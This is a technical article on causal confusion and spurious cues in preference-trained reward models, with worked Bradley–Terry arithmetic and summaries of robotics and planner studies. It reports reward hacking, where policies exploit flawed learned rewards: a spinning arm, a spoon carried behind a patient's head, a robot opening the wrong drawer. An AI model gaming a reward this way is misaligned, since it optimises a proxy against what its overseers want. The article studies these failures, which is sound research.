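# Causal confusion and spurious history cues in reward models trained on preferences

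## What does it mean for a reward model to confuse a correlate with a cause?

A reward model is a function, fitted to human judgments, that scores an AI agent's behaviour. Developers use one when people can recognise good behaviour but nobody can write down a formula for it. People compare examples, a learning algorithm finds a score that agrees with their answers, and a second algorithm trains the agent to earn a high score. However, a score can agree with every answer and still depend on something that merely accompanied good behaviour in the examples.

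*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that has to learn to pick up a box large enough to store toys. Every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, and the annotator always prefers the large red one because of its size. Colour predicts these preferences just as well, so a model that scores boxes by redness makes no errors on the training data. But that model may score a small red box above a large blue one. Causal confusion is the usual name for this error, in which a model relies on features that predict the judgments instead of the features that caused them. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls it "reward confusion".

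### From comparisons to a policy

Many later studies follow the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). At each step, the world is in some state s (for a robot arm, the positions and speeds of its joints and of nearby objects) and the agent takes an action a. The sequence of states and actions from one run is a trajectory, and a shorter stretch of it is a segment. Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of segments as one- to two-second video clips and asked which was better. People could also answer that the two were equally good or that they could not compare them. The researchers excluded the pairs that people could not compare.

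The reward model r gives every step a number, r(s, a), and the score of a segment is the sum over its steps. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Only the difference in score matters. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way. Training then looks for the r that makes the recorded answers most probable, which means minimising

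loss(r) = − Σ log P(preferred segment over rejected segment)

where the sum runs over all comparisons. If the model gave 95% to the answer the person chose, that comparison adds about 0.05 to the loss. If it gave 5%, the comparison adds about 3. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because human raters slip at a roughly constant rate even when one clip is far better.

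In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) treat preference learning for language models as a problem in causal inference. They point out that comparisons leave some things undetermined, including the absolute level of the reward. This ambiguity is harmless, because adding any function of the prompt to the score leaves every predicted preference the same.

The ambiguity in the box example matters because weights that fit the training data equally well can give different predictions on new pairs. Suppose the score is w₁ × size + w₂ × redness, where size is 1 for large and 0 for small, and redness is 1 for red and 0 for blue. Every training pair sets a large red box against a small blue one, so the difference in score is always w₁ + w₂, and the loss depends only on that sum. The weights (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1.5, 1.5) therefore fit equally well, and each gives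 the annotator's choice a probability of 95%. When a large blue box is compared with a small red one, the difference is w₁ − w₂, and the same weights give the large box probabilities of 95%, 5% and 50%. More training pairs of the original kind would not distinguish between these weights. Gradient descent that starts with both weights at zero will reach the even split, because every step changes both weights by the same amount.

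Once the reward model exists, reinforcement learning uses it to train the policy, the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. The policy acts, the reward model scores each step, and the algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the total score. In the system of Christiano and colleagues, this training ran alongside the labelling. The policy produced new trajectories, people compared segments from them, and the algorithm refitted the reward model to the growing set of answers. The policy itself learns only from the model's scores, so if the model rewards redness, the policy learns to move the arm toward red.

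Developers of language models often skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the policy directly to the comparisons with the same kind of loss. The implicit score of a response is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the policy and its probability under a fixed reference model. The arithmetic of the boxes also applies to DPO.

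### Causes, biases and bystanders

The true reward is the score that reflects what people want. Researchers who study causal confusion usually write it as a formula and use that formula to generate the labels, so that they can check afterwards what a policy achieved. A causal feature is one that the true reward depends on, like the size of the box. Every other feature is a nuisance feature. Nuisance features can come to predict labels in two different ways.

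If the annotator wants toy storage but also likes red, and picks the red box whenever the sizes are close, redness causes the label without making the box any better. If the annotator does not care about colour, and the red boxes in the laboratory just happened to be the large ones, redness affects neither the box's worth nor the annotator's answer.

Repainting the boxes so that colour no longer tracks size separates the two cases. An annotator who is indifferent to colour keeps choosing by size, and the new comparisons push the model's weight on redness towards zero. An annotator who likes red keeps choosing partly by colour, and a model that learns this predicts the annotator correctly but misjudges the boxes. Strictly speaking, only the first case is causal confusion, because the model relied on a feature that did not influence the annotator's choices. In the second case the bias is in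 the labels themselves, so better statistical methods applied to the same labels will not remove it.

The literature does not always distinguish bystanders, which only correlate with human preferences, from biases, which influence those preferences independently of quality. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) count length and formality among their "spurious" features and allow that such features may sway annotators. However, their formal analysis assumes that human preferences don't change when these features change but quality stays the same, so it covers bystanders but not biases.

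A reward model can also misuse a feature that is causal. For a feeding robot, the distance between spoon and mouth matters. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) reports a learned reward that used the signed difference instead of the absolute difference, and so favoured moving the spoon behind the patient's head.

Tien and colleagues represent this setup as a causal graph, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Causal features x have arrows to the true reward, while nuisance features z do not but may still correlate with x, either because the two share a cause or because of how the researchers collected the data. The label has arrows from the rewards of the two trajectories and from a term η for the labeler's unrecorded biases and errors. Another version adds hidden features u, which affect the true reward,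 and through it the label, but are not inputs to the reward model.

If a hidden cause u affects the labels, and a feature z correlates with u but does not affect the labels itself, then giving weight to z improves the reward model's predictions, both on the old comparisons and on new ones from the same source. The predicted reward then depends on z even though the labels do not. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) draws this dependence as an arrow from non-causal factors, such as response length, to the predicted reward, and attributes reward hacking, in which policies exploit flaws in a score, to that path.

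Kobalczyk and van der Schaar add an earlier cause, the labeler's own situation. Medical experts ask more specialised questions than other people, and they also like answers full of jargon. When users write the prompts and judge the responses, expertise affects both what people compare and which response wins. A model fitted to the pooled judgments cannot distinguish jargon that suited the question from jargon that suited the person who asked it.

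### Rewards that depend on history

In the standard setup the reward for a step depends on that step alone. People who watch a whole run may well judge a step by what came before it. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, allow for this with a memory state h, which starts at a fixed value h₀:

G(trajectory) = Σ R(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1}), where h_{t+1} = δ(h_t, s_t, a_t)

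At step t, the rule δ computes the new memory from the old memory, the current state and the current action. R then scores the step using the new memory, which is why the memory's index is t+1. The sum G is the value of the whole trajectory. A reward of this kind is history-dependent, or non-Markovian. The memory affects the scores but not what happens next in the environment. Early and colleagues fitted their models to numerical totals and left pairwise comparisons for later work, but the definition also works for comparisons if G(A) and G(B) replace r(A) and r(B) in the Bradley–Terry formula.

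What h contains varies a good deal from one system to another:

- A step count. In a task called Timer, a treasure zone costs the agent one point per step up to step 50 and pays one point per step after that. The state gives only the agent's position, so h has to count.
- An event flag. In a task called Key, the treasure pays nothing until the agent has visited another zone to collect a key. There h is 0 at first, and switches to 1 for good when the agent gets the key.
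- A previous-step value. For Atari games, Christiano and colleagues computed the reward from the last four observations. One frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving.
- A learned memory. Early and colleagues used an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a list of numbers from step to step and learns δ from the data. They limited the list to two numbers, and after training on Timer those two numbers traced out the passage of time along a curve.

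The policy needs the memory state too. Without information about whether it holds the key, an agent has no basis for choosing whether to head for the treasure. In experiments by Early and colleagues, agents without this information did poorly even when trained on the true reward.

Like other features, a history feature can cause the true reward, reflect a bias in people's ratings, or merely correlate with the reward. The key flag is a cause. The peak-end rule, people's habit of judging an experience mostly by its most intense moment and its end, is a source of bias. Because of it, a memory of the best moment so far might predict a person's rating even if the true reward is a plain sum. Early and colleagues leave open whether an agent should serve such a bias or correct for it, that is, whether the bias belongs in the true reward.

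Episode length is an example of a correlate that isn't a cause. Many simulated environments end the episode when the robot falls over. Christiano and colleagues found that such endings reveal information about the task, so they removed all variable-length episodes. Had they kept them, the number of steps could have predicted people's answers even though no one was judging by length.

### Overfitting and goal misgeneralization

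A model overfits when it learns accidents of its training sample. The standard check is to test it on data held out from training. Christiano and colleagues held out about 37% of the comparisons for each of their models, and adjusted a penalty on large weights until the loss on the held-out comparisons was between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. The box model that scores redness would pass this kind of check, because the held-out comparisons contain the same large red boxes.

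Tien and colleagues call the resulting failure reward misidentification. The learned reward has low test error, but a policy that optimises it performs poorly on the true reward. This happened in all three of their main robot tasks.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured the gap in accuracy between the two kinds of test for language-model responses. They defined the true reward as one quarter of a response's truthfulness score plus three quarters of its instruction-following score, and built training sets with different correlations between the two scores. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on new comparisons from the same distribution fell from 69.3% to 67.6%, while accuracy on comparisons where the correlation was negative fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. Both features are causal here, so the error comes from how the model combined them, not from reliance on a non-causal feature.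 Some of the gap was present even at zero correlation, so confusion cannot explain all of it.

More data cures overfitting. Whether it cures causal confusion is a harder question, and the sources pull in different directions. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues studied DPO for a model whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features, under the approximation that differences in score are small. Take one causal feature c and one spurious feature s, and write Δc and Δs for the winner's value minus the loser's. Their solution then gives s a weight proportional to

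E[Δc²] · E[Δs] − E[Δc · Δs] · E[Δc]

where E is the average over the training distribution. The number of comparisons does not appear. A follow-up by Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, describes the two routes by which s gains weight. Winners may simply have more of s on average, or s may vary together with c and inherit some of its predictive power, which they call leakage.

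But under the theorem the weight is only "generically" nonzero, with an important exception when the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model on c alone. In that case, under the same approximation, the two terms cancel exactly and the weight on s goes to zero with unlimited data, as ordinary statistics predicts for a correctly specified model. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar likewise describe their own result as a problem of limited data that would in principle disappear in an infinite sample.

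So more comparisons of the same kind should help if the model receives every cause as input, has the right form, and gets unbiased labels on examples where cause and correlate don't always occur together. They will not help if a cause is hidden, or if cause and correlate always occur together, as with the boxes. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a LessWrong post about the work on DPO, reports that more data did not fix the problem in a small neural network with artificial data. When the researchers reversed the spurious correlation at test time, accuracy was around 25%, well below chance, and stayed there as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

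Goal misgeneralization is a different failure, in which the training reward is correct but the policy still learns the wrong goal. In the video game CoinRun, the standard example, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so an agent rewarded for reaching the coin can learn to run to the right instead. Tien and colleagues distinguish the two failures by whether the true reward is available during training. The distinction is less clear with DPO, which has no separate reward model to inspect, and the LessWrong post uses "goal misgeneralization" for a policy that picks up spurious features from correct preference labels.

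When there is a separate reward model, one can locate the error by having it score the large blue box and the small red one. If it ranks the large box higher but the arm still reaches for the small one, the policy has misgeneralized, and further training on such pairs can correct it. If it ranks the small box higher, further training against it will only reinforce the arm's choice of the wrong box.

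## Can a reward model predict preferences well and still teach the wrong behaviour?

Yes, and the best-known evidence comes from simulated robots. Tien and colleagues presented the first systematic study at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2023. Earlier evidence was mostly anecdotes about Atari games, robot navigation and fine-tuned language models. The study began with conditions that should favour the reward model: plenty of data, error-free labels and every input that the true reward depends on. The models predicted held-out preferences well, but the policies trained on them were poor or useless.

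### The experiment

Each task came with a known formula for the true reward. In Reacher, an arm with two joints has to bring its fingertip to a target, and each step earns

r = −‖fingertip − target‖ − ‖torque‖²

so the arm does best by getting there and then using as little force as possible. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth. Its reward combines the spoon's distance from the mouth, the robot's effort, where the food ends up, and comfort terms such as the force on the patient. In Itch Scratching, the robot has to scratch a spot on a person's arm. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the spot, has moved more than a minimum distance since the last contact, and presses no harder than a set limit.

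To make training data, the researchers trained an expert policy on the true reward, then made it take a random action at each step with probability ε, which ranged from 0 (always expert) to 1 (always random). They collected 324 trajectories per task and compared each with every other, which gave 52,326 pairs. In each pair, they labelled the trajectory with the higher true reward as preferred. Another 60 trajectories supplied 1,770 test pairs. The reward model was a small neural network with two hidden layers. They then used reinforcement learning to train a policy on its scores for a million steps. The results are averages over three random seeds.

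A bad policy doesn't prove that the reward was bad, because the reinforcement learning may have failed. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) had already made this objection to judging rewards by the policies they produce. Tien and colleagues therefore trained a comparison policy, GT (for "ground truth"), on the true reward. They then used the learned reward to score both GT and PREF, the policy trained on it. If PREF scores higher, the optimiser succeeded in increasing the learned reward, and the fault lies in that reward.

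| Task | Test accuracy | Success rate, PREF / GT | Learned reward, PREF / GT | True reward, PREF / GT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.966 | 0.100 / 0.827 | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 |
| Feeding | 0.976 | 0.603 / 0.990 | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 |
| Itch Scratching | 0.928 | 0.013 / 0.970 | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 |

PREF has the higher learned score and the lower true score in every row. Feeding is the mildest case because its policy still succeeded 60% of the time.

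The effect of more data varied by task. As the number of comparisons rose from 780 to 7,140 to 52,326, Feeding's success rate rose from 0.057 to 0.437 to 0.603, while Itch Scratching's stayed near zero. Reacher's success rate rose from 0.040 to 0.100, but its true reward fell from −13.3 to −42.7 even though test accuracy improved. In a fourth task, Lunar Lander, a model with 94.3% test accuracy produced a policy with a true reward of −747, compared with 179 for GT.

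These accuracies are less impressive than they look. The 52,326 pairs come from only 324 trajectories, all generated by the same expert with different amounts of noise. Almost any sensible measure ranks a nearly flawless run above a nearly random one, and the test set contains the same kinds of pairs. Accuracy also depends only on which trajectory the model gives the higher total reward. Errors at individual steps can cancel out in that total, but a policy can learn to repeat whichever step the model overrates.

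### A spinning arm and a misplaced spoon

In Reacher, PREF folds the arm and spins it as fast as it can. The reward model correctly gave a lower score to a trajectory where the arm was merely folded than to one where it reached the target. But in the training data, states with high angular velocity had slightly higher rewards on average, and the model gave velocity a small positive weight.

The true reward doesn't depend on velocity, but a small weight on it does little harm while velocities stay in their usual range. Suppose, for illustration, that each unit of velocity adds 0.1 to the score and that velocities in the training data differ by about one unit. The resulting error is about 0.1 per step, which rarely changes the winner of a comparison. An arm that spins at 50 units earns an extra 5 points per step, which could easily outweigh the penalty for missing the target. The model also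 had the wrong sign on one component of the distance to the target, and it rewarded torque at the second joint instead of penalising it.

In the example where the spoon goes behind the patient's head, the learned reward depends on a feature that does matter, the spoon's position relative to the mouth. Let d be this position along the front-to-back axis, negative in front of the face and positive behind it. The true reward falls as the distance |d| grows. When d is negative, −|d| equals d, so "closer is better" and "larger d is better" are the same rule. The rules differ only once the spoon has passed the mouth, and few training trajectories went that far. The learned reward kept rising with d, and the policy carried the spoon to the head and beyond it.

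On Itch Scratching, the reward model made both kinds of error. It used a signed difference instead of a distance, and it gave too much weight to the movement of two of the robot's joints. The resulting policy turned the last section of the arm in circles while keeping the tool near the itch.

I think the spoon is partly a case of bad extrapolation rather than causal confusion, because distance from the mouth really is a cause of the reward. This affects the remedy, since deleting irrelevant inputs would stop the spinning arm from exploiting velocity but could not correct the sign of the spoon's position.

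### Three ways to measure the error

Tien and colleagues used three tools to find out what the models had learned.

A gradient saliency map shows, for each input at each step of a run, how much a slight change in that input changes the score. The researchers paired these maps with a record of how widely each input varied during the run. Both were useful for the spinning arm, because the gradient on velocity was small but velocity varied enormously. The method comes from *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), which recommends such maps mainly for generating hypotheses, because a gradient describes only the effect of small changes. Testing a hypothesis requires counterfactual inputs, such as a state in which only the spoon has moved.

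The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the data that trained the reward model. To estimate it, the researchers trained a classifier on 50 trajectories from each source to tell which source a state and action came from. If p and q are the two distributions, the classifier's log-odds approximate log p(x)/q(x), and their average over samples from p estimates the divergence from p to q. The study reports the sum of the divergences in both directions. A large value means that the policy's states and actions differ greatly from those in the training data, which may or may not be bad.

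EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, compares two reward functions directly. Gleave and colleagues designed it to ignore differences that don't affect which policy is best. Doubling every reward is one such difference. Another is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount factor and Φ is any function of the state. Over a long run these terms cancel, except for one that depends on the starting state. EPIC removes them by converting each reward R to a standard form:

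C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters are states and actions drawn at random. EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over some chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution, and turns it into a distance:

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

Perfect agreement gives 0, no correlation gives 0.707 and perfect disagreement gives 1.

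The choice of coverage distribution matters. Gleave and colleagues proved that optimising the wrong reward reduces the true return by at most 16K‖R‖₂D/(1−γ), where ‖R‖₂ measures the size of the true reward. K must be large enough that K times a transition's probability under the coverage distribution is at least its probability under either reward's optimal policy. If the policy mostly visits transitions that the training data almost never contain, K is huge and the bound guarantees nothing. A learned reward can therefore be very close to the true one on the training data and far from it on the policy's data.

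EPIC's standard form combines states and actions drawn independently, so it evaluates learned rewards on transitions unlike any in training. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that the learned reward's values on these transitions are inaccurate, so small differences in EPIC distance deserve some caution.

### Distractors, capacity and noise

Tien and colleagues next changed one part of the setup at a time.

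Eight of Reacher's 13 inputs are nuisance features, which the study calls distractors: the joint angles, the angular velocities and the target's coordinates. Removing all of them improved the policy drastically, and performance fell almost linearly with the number left in. Removing them also raised test accuracy slightly, so the data contained some evidence that these inputs were irrelevant. In Itch Scratching, removing the distractors lowered the estimated KL divergence from 18.7 to 8.6. In Feeding, however, removing them brought no apparent benefit, as one would expect if the main error was getting the sign of a causal feature wrong, and the KL divergence rose from 4.7 to 7.0.

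This is the study's strongest evidence that irrelevant inputs cause part of the problem, because the researchers changed the inputs and the behaviour changed. The saliency maps alone could not have established this causal link.

A larger network had no consistent effect. With the largest dataset, Feeding improved steadily as the network grew, but Reacher improved at first and then fell below its starting point. On the smallest dataset, larger networks did worse. The EPIC distances for two network sizes are more revealing:

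| Hidden layers | Distance on reward-training data | Distance on policy's data |
|---|---|---|
| 128, 64 | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| 256, 256, 256 | 0.210 | 0.707 |

As correlations with the true reward, the results on the training data are 0.91 for the larger network and 0.89 for the smaller one, so the larger one looks marginally better. On the policy's data, the correlation is about 0.28 for the smaller network and about 0.00 for the larger one, whose scores there had essentially no linear relation to the true reward.

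For label noise, the researchers simulated four imperfect users:

- A stochastic user chooses according to the Bradley–Terry probabilities, and so sometimes picks the worse of two similar trajectories.
- A myopic user discounts earlier steps by 1% per step, so that a step 100 steps before the end counts for about 37% as much as the last one.
- A skipping user declines to compare two trajectories that both fall below a quality threshold.
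- A mistaken user gives the wrong answer 10% of the time.

Reward models trained on noisy answers from the stochastic and skipping users matched or beat the test accuracy of the model trained on error-free answers, but produced far worse policies. Some models with a validation accuracy of 0.995 led to worse behaviour than models that were trained on less data and reached only 0.985. Noise and distractors together reduced policy performance more than either did alone.

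Training on more of the stochastic user's noisy comparisons appeared to make the policy worse. This is odd because only about 2.8% of the labels went against the true order, and the errors followed exactly the model that the training loss assumes, so enough varied data of this kind should in principle recover the true reward. The labels were not biased, so the likely causes are gaps in the data or the way the network filled them, but the experiment doesn't separate the two. The result for the skipping user is easier to understand. If nobody compares bad trajectories with each other, the model learns little about which kinds of failure are worst.

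The EPIC rankings were again opposite on the two kinds of data. In Feeding, the reward trained on stochastic labels was closer to the true reward than the error-free one on the training data (0.136 against 0.165) but further from it on the policy's data (0.164 against 0.130). These differences are small, since all four distances correspond to correlations between 0.94 and 0.97, and with three seeds they are only weak evidence. The KL estimates mostly fit the same pattern. Noise raised the divergence from 4.7 to 13.2 in Feeding with distractors, but lowered it slightly, from 7.4 to 6.7, in Reacher with the large dataset.

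Hiding causal features from the model also did harm. Itch Scratching improved sharply only when the researchers supplied a ready-made flag for a successful scratch. Neither a KL divergence penalty nor repeated querying during training solved the problem.

### When more data removes the confusion

The results were different for HalfCheetah, a task in which a two-legged simulated animal has to run forward. With 780 comparisons, they followed the familiar pattern, with a learned reward of 1,608 for PREF and 1,101 for GT. With 7,140 comparisons, the two were almost equal, at 684 and 676. With 52,326, the learned reward was much higher for GT, at 816 compared with 191 for PREF.

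Tien and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the task. The true reward depends essentially on forward velocity, which the model receives as an input, so there is little to get wrong. However, the policy trained on the largest dataset was still poor, with a true reward of 1,237 against 3,447 for GT and a success rate of 33% against 86%. The researchers blame the reinforcement learning, since a better optimiser should have found a policy like GT.

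That is a reasonable reading, but the check is more conclusive in one direction. If the learned reward scores PREF above GT, it is certainly wrong about those two policies. If it scores GT higher, it is right about those two, but a third policy that the optimiser never found might still get a higher learned reward than both while doing badly on the true reward.

The whole study also depends on synthetic labels. These come from a formula, so they don't vary with fatigue or changes of mind, and they always distinguish between similar trajectories. Each simulated user has one simple flaw, while real people have several at once and may be unable to say which trajectory is better.

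### Tests with people and planners

Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, tested learned rewards with human labels. They used a planner that searches for high-scoring actions at every step, rather than training a policy by reinforcement learning. The planner starts from the plan of a policy that imitates the labelled data, makes 256 noisy variants of the next 20 actions, and scores each variant by adding up its learned reward. It then averages the variants, with weights proportional to exp(score/λ), and executes the first action of the averaged plan. A lower λ concentrates the weight on the top-scoring plans, so the planner optimises the learned reward more aggressively. The planner used the true simulator to predict the results of its actions, so errors in predicted physics could not explain the failures.

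Crowd workers provided the labels for HalfCheetah and for Hopper, a one-legged robot. For two robot-arm tasks, opening a drawer and sliding a plate, Bakshi and Bose used synthetic labels and also labelled pairs themselves without knowing the true returns. The table gives the true return in each case.

| Task and labels | Imitating policy alone | Gentle search (λ = 3) | Hard search (λ = 0.01) | Hard search, true reward |
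|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 2,000 crowd labels | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopper, 2,000 crowd labels | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Drawer, 300 human labels | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Plate, 500 synthetic labels | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

Harder search against the learned reward lowered the true return in every row. Hopper is weak evidence, because hard search did badly there even with the true reward. The most striking case is the drawer with human labels, where the reward model had the highest held-out accuracy in the study (0.97), but the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs under hard search.

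A short calculation shows why held-out accuracy gave no warning. Let J be a plan's true return and Ĵ its learned return. Consider a simpler planner that gives plan i the weight 1 + (Ĵᵢ − mean Ĵ)/λ, with λ large enough to keep every weight positive. Compared with equal weights, the average true return changes by Cov(J, Ĵ)/λ, which one can rewrite as

true gain = ρ × σ(J) × s

Here σ(J) is the spread of true returns among the candidate plans, s = σ(Ĵ)/λ measures how unequal the weights are, and ρ is the correlation between true and learned returns among these candidates. When search is gentle, ρ also determines whether the exponential weights help or hurt. The formula does not include accuracy on the old comparisons. The drawer model trained on 500 synthetic labels had a held-out accuracy of 0.88 but a ρ of 0.07. The Hopper model's scores barely correlated with the true reward on the labelled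 data (0.08 per step), yet its ρ was 0.66.

The labeller could not decide 55 of the 300 drawer pairs, and the human labels apparently failed because those close calls contained information that the planner needed. When Bakshi and Bose used the true returns to order all 300 pairs, the drawer opened in 6 of 10 runs. When they ordered only the pairs that the labeller had decided, it never opened. Synthetic labels would normally hide this problem because a formula can order even close pairs. But synthetic experiments can also overstate the danger. In plate-sliding, hard search reached 1,066 with human labels and 499 with synthetic labels on the same pairs.

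Only some of these failures resemble the spinning arm. With synthetic drawer labels, the learned score of the executed behaviour rose sharply as its true return fell, the pattern Tien and colleagues found. With human labels, both fell. Bakshi and Bose interpret this as the planner choosing plans that look good at the time but no longer do when it replans at the next step. Comparing learned scores could miss this kind of failure. The study confirms the gap between accuracy and behaviour, but it doesn't show that causal confusion produced the gap, because it didn't manipulate irrelevant features.

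More labels helped in some cases. With 2,000 synthetic labels, hard search on the drawer task reached 948, better than the imitating policy, but on plate-sliding it still fell to 319. On a window-opening task, search helped at every label count.

### Success that hides a failure

A rising success rate can be as misleading as high accuracy. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from Robometer, a general-purpose reward model that scores camera images against a written instruction. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of attempts that opened the wrong drawer also rose, by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's own task-completion signal instead raised success by 13.9 points and left the rate of wrong-drawer failures about the same.

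Before training, a randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure about 85% of the time, but it outscored a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The overall figure was higher because most failures accomplished little and were easy to recognise. The proportions that Luo and colleagues report imply that successes outscored these other failures about 91% of the time.

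Under the kind of optimisation the study analyses, an outcome becomes more common when its score exceeds the average score of the outcomes it replaces. Wrong-drawer failures can therefore increase without scoring higher than successes. Opening the wrong drawer scored much higher than fumbling, so training replaced fumbles with both successes and wrong-drawer failures. The same thing happened on a physical robot, where successes rose from 10.8% to 17.5% of trials and wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2%.

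### How much does accuracy matter, then?

*ResponseRank* (2025), however, reports that in three simulated locomotion tasks and a highway-merging task, a training method with generally higher reward-model accuracy also led to better policies. This does not contradict the failures above, because accuracy can indicate policy quality on average without revealing a disastrous error.

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, found a weaker link between predicting preferences and producing good policies. Their method predicted preferences as well as or better than the alternatives for a given number of labels, but its policies were only competitive. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) reports that, on a Hopper dataset rich in expert behaviour, a reward model whose scores had a correlation of −0.09 with the true reward produced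 a better policy than one with a correlation of 0.55.

At least two things could explain such a result. Plain correlation, unlike EPIC, is sensitive to potential shaping, so a reward can correlate poorly with the true reward and still favour the same policy. These experiments also used offline reinforcement learning, which trains on a fixed set of trajectories and usually keeps the policy close to them. Errors in the reward can do less harm there, and if most of the trajectories come from an expert, staying close to them is already a good strategy.

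Hwang and colleagues tested causal confusion more directly by changing only the correlation in a simulated version of their box example. Within each task, the larger of two cubes always had the same colour in training. A standard Bradley–Terry model for picking up the cube scored 98.0% on new pairs of the same kind and 54.0% after the researchers swapped the colours. With camera images as input, accuracy fell from 83.3% to 16.7%, so the model was mostly choosing by colour. But the model for pushing the cube, which used the same kind of numerical inputs as the first, kept 98.7% accuracy after the swap, so even a perfect correlation in the data doesn't guarantee that a model will rely on the wrong feature.

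For the version of this baseline trained on two tasks at once, increasing the number of comparisons per task from 200 to 2,000 raised accuracy on colour-swapped picking only from 57.3% to 69.3%.

Hwang and colleagues also found that accuracy under changed conditions had a correlation of 0.924 with policy success in a separate set of manipulation tasks. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) argues that, for language models, accuracy on benchmark responses can mislead if the policy writes different kinds of responses. A test set is useful to the extent that it resembles what the policy will eventually do, which is hard to arrange before the policy exists.

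## Why might access to history give a reward model more false cues?

In Tien and colleagues' Reacher experiments, the policy did worse almost in proportion to the number of irrelevant inputs to the reward model. Those inputs described only the current step. Access to history can add more irrelevant inputs, such as a step count, a flag for each past event, an earlier position or a learned memory.

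Unlike most other inputs, history features also carry evidence of the agent's skill, because the same policy produces every step of a run. Skill predicts how good the later steps will be, so a feature that records the past can predict people's answers even if they don't care about the past when judging the later steps.

### How correlated inputs share the weight

Suppose a linear Bradley–Terry model has one causal feature c and one history feature z. In every training pair, one segment is one unit higher on both features, and annotators prefer it 88% of the time. The difference in score is w_c + w_z, and a difference of 2 gives a probability of 88%, so any two weights that add up to 2 fit the data perfectly. As with the boxes, the comparisons don't determine the split, so it depends on the learning algorithm. Many algorithms penalise the sum of the squared weights, which, for weights that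 add up to 2, is smallest when both are 1.

Suppose one policy does the task well and reaches c = 10 and z = 10, which scores 20. Another ignores the task and pushes z up to 30 with c = 0, which scores 30. Reinforcement learning will favour the second policy, even though its true reward is zero.

More history features make the problem worse. If k of them rise and fall together with c, the smallest-norm fit gives each of the k + 1 features a weight of 2/(k + 1). With nine history features, the cause gets 0.2 and the history features get 1.8 in total. A policy that ignores the task then beats the good one once its history features each exceed about 11, compared with 20 when there is only one history feature.

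The features' units also affect how the weight is divided. Suppose z changes by ten units whenever c changes by one, as a raw step count easily might. The smallest-norm weights are then about 0.02 for c and 0.2 for z, and the history feature accounts for 99% of the predicted difference. Rescaling the inputs to a common range removes this advantage, but the two features still share the weight evenly.

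### What a few exceptions can teach the model

In real data, c and z will sometimes disagree. Suppose the labels depend on c alone, with a true weight of 2, and in one pair out of a hundred the segment with the higher c has the lower z. For these pairs the difference in score is w_c − w_z, and fitting the labels moves it towards 2. With unlimited data, only the weights (2, 0) fit both kinds of pair.

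With only 1,000 comparisons, 1% disagreement between c and z leaves about ten that help to separate the two weights. The usual large-sample formula for logistic regression gives w_z a standard error of roughly 0.5, so an estimate of 0.5 or even 1 would not be very surprising. If c and z disagreed in half of the pairs, the standard error would be 0.1. Matching that precision with 1% disagreement would take about 25 times as many comparisons.

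The error barely lowers held-out accuracy. On the pairs where c and z disagree, the weights (1, 1) are right 50% of the time and the weights (2, 0) are right 88% of the time. But these pairs make up only 1% of the test set, so overall accuracy differs by about 0.4 percentage points.

The argument also assumes that the model measures c accurately. If that measurement is noisy, z can keep some weight even with unlimited data, because z adds information about the true value of c. A similar difficulty arises in practice when the model has to infer a cause from many inputs. In Itch Scratching, where the true reward depends on history, Tien and colleagues gave the reward model the tool's previous position and force, but it failed to learn the scratching motion. They suspect that it relied on simple correlations that held throughout each run instead of a relation among many variables, each of which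 matters only in some contexts.

### When a step count cancels out

A step count looks like an obvious false cue, but some comparisons contain no information about it at all. Suppose the model gives each step the score r(s, a) + f(t), where t is the step count and f is any function. For two segments A and B with the same length and the same starting time, the difference in score is

[Σ r_A + Σ f(t)] − [Σ r_B + Σ f(t)] = Σ r_A − Σ r_B

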